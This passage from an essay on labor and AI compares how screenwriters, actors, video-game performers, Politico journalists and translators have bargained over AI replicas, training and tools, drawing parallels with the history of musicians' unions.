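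The clauses about AI don't require studios to hire anyone, but a separate rule requires many television series to employ two writers during production in addition to the head writer. From 2027 the rule will cover more pay-TV and streaming series. Software cannot count as a writer, so studios cannot use it to fill those jobs. The rule resembles Broadway's staffing minimums and may protect more jobs than the AI clauses.

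The guild did less well on training. In 2023 it only reserved the right to argue that training AI on members' scripts broke the contract or the law, as LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reported. The 2026 contract requires studios to notify the guild when they license scripts for training. The contract text obliges the studio only to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026), although the guild's guide could leave readers thinking that the notice must include payment for writers.

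Even that duty applies only if an unaffiliated company pays the studio to license the scripts and uses them to train a commercial system open to the public. Under this clause, a studio that trains an in-house system on its own scripts does not have to tell the guild.

The guild had priorities other than AI in 2026. Writing jobs had become scarcer, and its health plan's costs had risen 13 percent a year since 2019. After about three weeks of talks, it won a projected $321 million in additional health funding, according to PBS News' *Screenwriters union reaches four-year tentative agreement with Hollywood studios*. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary of the deal "fairly light" on AI. An out-of-work writer may well need health insurance more urgently than a better clause on AI training, but the guild is now bound by the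 current clause for four years.

No arbitrator appears to have ruled publicly on the screenwriters' AI terms. The disclosure rule must be hard to enforce, since a writer may be unable to tell whether an executive's notes came from a chatbot. The guild depends on the studios to protect writers' work from AI training, much as session players depend on record companies. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios, urging them to stop AI companies from taking that work.

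### Actors and their replicas

Under the actors' 2023 contract, a producer who wants a digital replica to perform something the actor never performed needs the actor's signed or initialled consent (Loeb & Loeb, *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV Theatrical Contract*, 2023). The producer owns the replica. But the producer must normally give 48 hours' notice before scanning an actor, and must ask again, and usually pay again, before using the replica in another project (SAG-AFTRA, *A.I. Digital Replicas*, 2024).

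The union acknowledged in its bulletin that a producer could go on using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the actor had consented before it began. Record companies had survived the AFM's second recording ban by releasing recordings they had stockpiled, and a studio might now do the same with replicas of actors.

The 2026 contract closed that gap and several others, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

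| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| A producer makes a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | Not explicit | Same protection as for a scan |
| A replica dubs the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| A producer uses a replica that someone else made | Consent needed, pay negotiable | At least the daily minimum, plus any residuals |
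| A strike begins after the actor has consented | Agreed uses could continue | No use where the actor could refuse to work |
| A producer stores a replica | No specific rules | Limited access and reasonable security |

Requiring consent does not help actors when a producer generates a performer who resembles no one in particular, such as the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood. Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask producers to pay a human actor's wage into a fund whenever they used a performer like this. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider this "Tilly Tax" because they did not yet use such performers. The union had already won something similar from record companies, which pay royalties on synthetic vocals into a fund for singers.

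The studios instead stated that they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to do so must notify the union and bargain. The union can take violations to arbitration and seek more money than a human actor would have earned. The option to seek more is the best part of the clause, because if the penalty were capped at the actor's wage, breaking the rule would cost no more than obeying it.

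The two sides did not define "significant additional value". SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects each case to take about a month and is counting on the delay and uncertainty to deter producers. That may work better on a producer who has already booked a studio than on one who plans for the extra month.

The contract also lets a digital replica count as human performance. A producer therefore has to show that a synthetic performer offers more than a replica would, which steers work towards people who can consent and get paid. But producers could use one well-known actor's replica in roles that several lesser-known actors might have played. The definition of a synthetic performer excludes characters voiced by a person, so a producer could apparently hire a voice actor, generate the body and avoid the clause.

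SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2023 contract with 78 percent of the vote, on a turnout of 38 percent (SAG-AFTRA, 2023), and the 2026 contract with 91.4 percent (Screen Daily, 2026). The 2026 contract also covered pay and a merger of two pension plans, so that vote does not measure support for the AI terms alone.

### Video games and Darth Vader

Video-game performers struck for nearly a year before approving a new agreement in July 2025 with 95 percent in favour, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) reports. An employer who uses a replica of an actor's voice must now pay the actor for each generated line of about ten words. For 3,000 words of new dialogue, the actor therefore receives the minimum for roughly 300 lines. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* adds that the employer must report how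 it calculated the pay within 90 days of the game's release.

If the replica improvises conversation with players, the minimum rises to 7.5 times the usual rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* (2025). Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, a protection that film actors got a year later.

The protections apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as the performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) warns that nobody has clearly defined the phrase. The result also qualifies if it is recognizable as a character the actor plays, which helps actors whose natural voices players never hear. But a company that altered or blended voices thoroughly enough might owe nothing. Musicians had the same difficulty with synthesizers, because nobody owned the sound of a trumpet.

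In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) objected that the employers' proposal left out earlier game work and anything publicly available online, which in its view made the AI protections "useless". The final agreement partly meets this objection by covering replicas made from outside material, such as a podcast interview, or by typing a performer's name into a generator. This applies only if the performer has had union work in the previous three years. The performer must normally consent to these replicas, but there is usually no minimum rate for them.

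SAG-AFTRA tried to enforce its rights while the strike was still on. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had agreed before his death to let a company use his archived recordings in this way, and the union did not object to that. But his consent did not protect the actors who used to imitate Vader, and they lost the work. The union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, complaining that the game's producer had given no notice and had not bargained over replacing them.

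The charge produced no ruling that other actors can rely on. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) says the union withdrew it that July, but the article cites social media posts and no official confirmation. By April 2026 Epic, the game's owner, was letting people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add talking AI characters, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

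### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. It required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to have human oversight and meet the company's ethical standards.

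That August Politico posted AI-generated summaries of the Democratic convention on its homepage, and later did the same for the vice-presidential debate. The union said that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide prohibits, and that management removed mistakes without publishing corrections (NewsGuild, *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*). In March 2025 the company launched Report-Builder, which generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers and cited the journalists' work.

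On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both products violated the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had given no proper notice, had not bargained, and had published errors without editorial review. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that after months of talks over the remedy, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and never to revive the summaries. Both accounts come from the winning side, but the shutdown is a clear result. The AFM could not get a shutdown from a film studio that broke the AFM's AI rules, because the musicians' only remedy is money.

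The union filed its first grievance in August 2024. The ruling came 15 months later, a year after the election that the summaries covered.

The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The union has some reason to worry about the word "yet", because better software could meet the newsroom's standards and an editor could glance at each summary before publication. But the requirement to give notice and bargain would apply however good the software became.

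The contract gives the journalists a say over new tools, but the AI clause does not guarantee a minimum number of jobs. The union said it represented more than 270 people when it announced the ruling and more than 225 when it announced the remedy. It did not explain the drop, which may have nothing to do with AI.

In November 2026, Politico was testing a service that lets subscribers use its energy reporting inside other companies' AI assistants (Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot), according to Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. These assistants could then write much the same kind of report that Politico's own tool had produced. It is uncertain whether the contract covers this.

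Most American journalists have no such contract. CJR's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* cites a 2022 survey in which about one in six belonged to a union and another 41 percent said they would join if they could. Even union members can learn late that their employer is using an AI tool. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* describes how a reporter at the Tacoma *News Tribune* recognized a colleague's feature about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar, which the owner's AI tool had rewritten without the colleague's byline. Reuters journalists want a share of what the agency earns by selling stories to AI companies, according to Shah's *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies* (2026). The AFM is suing record companies over much the same question.

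### Translators

Translators faced machine translation years before chatbots arrived. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labor markets between 2010 and 2023. Where use of Google Translate grew by one additional percentage point, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs without machine translation. Most of those jobs were never created, so nobody could have gone on strike to save them.

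Evidence on generative AI is weaker. The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36 percent said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Only 787 of the society's roughly 12,500 members answered, and people who had lost work had more reason to answer, so these figures cannot be extended to all translators. They show only that some translators had lost work within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

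Pay can fall even when the work continues. An agency runs a text through machine translation and hires a translator to correct the result, usually at a lower rate per word. If it pays 10 cents a word for translation and 5 cents for correction, the translator must get through twice as many words a day to earn the same, but a bad machine translation can take as long to fix as a new translation takes to write. The screenwriters' contract prohibits almost exactly this arrangement.

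Screenwriters also move from job to job, but studios hire them as employees, so American labor law lets them strike and bargain together. The law treats freelance translators as small businesses, so competition authorities consider an agreement among them on minimum rates to be price-fixing. In 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled against an international association of conference interpreters for setting minimum daily rates, even though its members were selling their own labor.

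The boundary is not fully settled. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that Puerto Rican jockeys could jointly refuse to race for better pay, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labor. Translators could make the same argument, but the decision binds courts only in Puerto Rico and part of New England. A freelancer who organized a boycott elsewhere would take a considerable legal risk for a raise of a few cents a word.

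Europe's leading case involved a Dutch union that had negotiated minimum fees for freelance musicians who substituted in orchestras. The European Union's highest court held in 2014 that competition law applied to such an agreement unless the musicians were self-employed in name only. A Dutch court later decided that they were, largely because substitutes have to attend rehearsals and follow the conductor. A translator who works at home for several agencies would find it harder to prove that they are effectively an employee.

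In 2022 the European Commission relaxed its position with guidelines that allow collective agreements by people who work alone and get at least half their income from one client. The Commission also said it would not act against agreements with clients that have at least ten staff or more than €2 million in yearly turnover, a group that includes the big agencies. European translators therefore have more legal room to bargain than American ones, but they still have to persuade an agency to negotiate when it can send the text to a translator in another country or use machine translation.

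### Why the musicians' history might apply

The contrast between screenwriters and translators is the best evidence that the power to stop work collectively improves the terms a profession gets. Both can be asked to fix a rough machine-made text. Screenwriters, who can shut down production together, get a first writer's pay for the job, while translators, who cannot, usually get a reduced rate. The comparison is imperfect because machine translation was useful long before AI could draft a passable script, but technology alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference in terms.

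Musicians' results varied for similar reasons. Film studios depend on actors as the BBC depended on musicians, while translation agencies can get the work done elsewhere, as the library music publishers did. Competition policy ended needletime, so even a profession that bargains collectively can lose its agreement if the government wants a freer market.

Like the musicians, these professions have found it easier to win money or control for the people a machine copies than for the people it replaces. The actors who had imitated Darth Vader, for example, were replaced and found it harder to win either.

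### Where the comparison breaks down

AI improves faster than the machines that musicians faced. Sound film also destroyed jobs quickly, but a record did much the same thing in 1948 as in 1942, so the AFM could use its experience of the first ban in the second. The actors' 2023 terms needed fixing within three years. Epic went from a single AI character to a tool for *Fortnite*'s creators in 11 months, less time than the Politico case took to reach a ruling. The actors' and screenwriters' contracts now run until 2030, and nobody knows what AI systems they will have to cover by then.

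Unions have partly allowed for this by negotiating contracts that require employers to give notice and bargain, regardless of what the software can do. But what a union gains from that bargaining depends on its power at the time, and it generally has less power halfway through a four-year contract than just before a strike.

AI also affects many occupations at once. Some displaced cinema musicians found work in other trades, but a translator who turns to copywriting, subtitling or editing today will encounter the same software there. A shared threat also gives unions more reason to help one another. Projectionists, who gained from sound film, did little for the musicians. In October 2026, the screenwriters', actors' and directors' unions and the AFM jointly filed a brief supporting *The New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

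The most serious difference is that clients can use AI themselves. Musicians could picket a cinema because it had employed an orchestra. Someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot has probably never employed a translator and has no contract to renegotiate. The same is true of a *Fortnite* player who builds a world with talking characters, or a reader who asks an assistant for the news.

Musicians faced a smaller version of this problem when composers began making library music alone at home, and they never solved it. Collective bargaining can protect translators only where they still work through a publisher or agency. Elsewhere they would have to seek payment from the AI companies. Literary translators who have kept their copyright might get it through a collective licence, but commercial translators often sign away their rights with each job.
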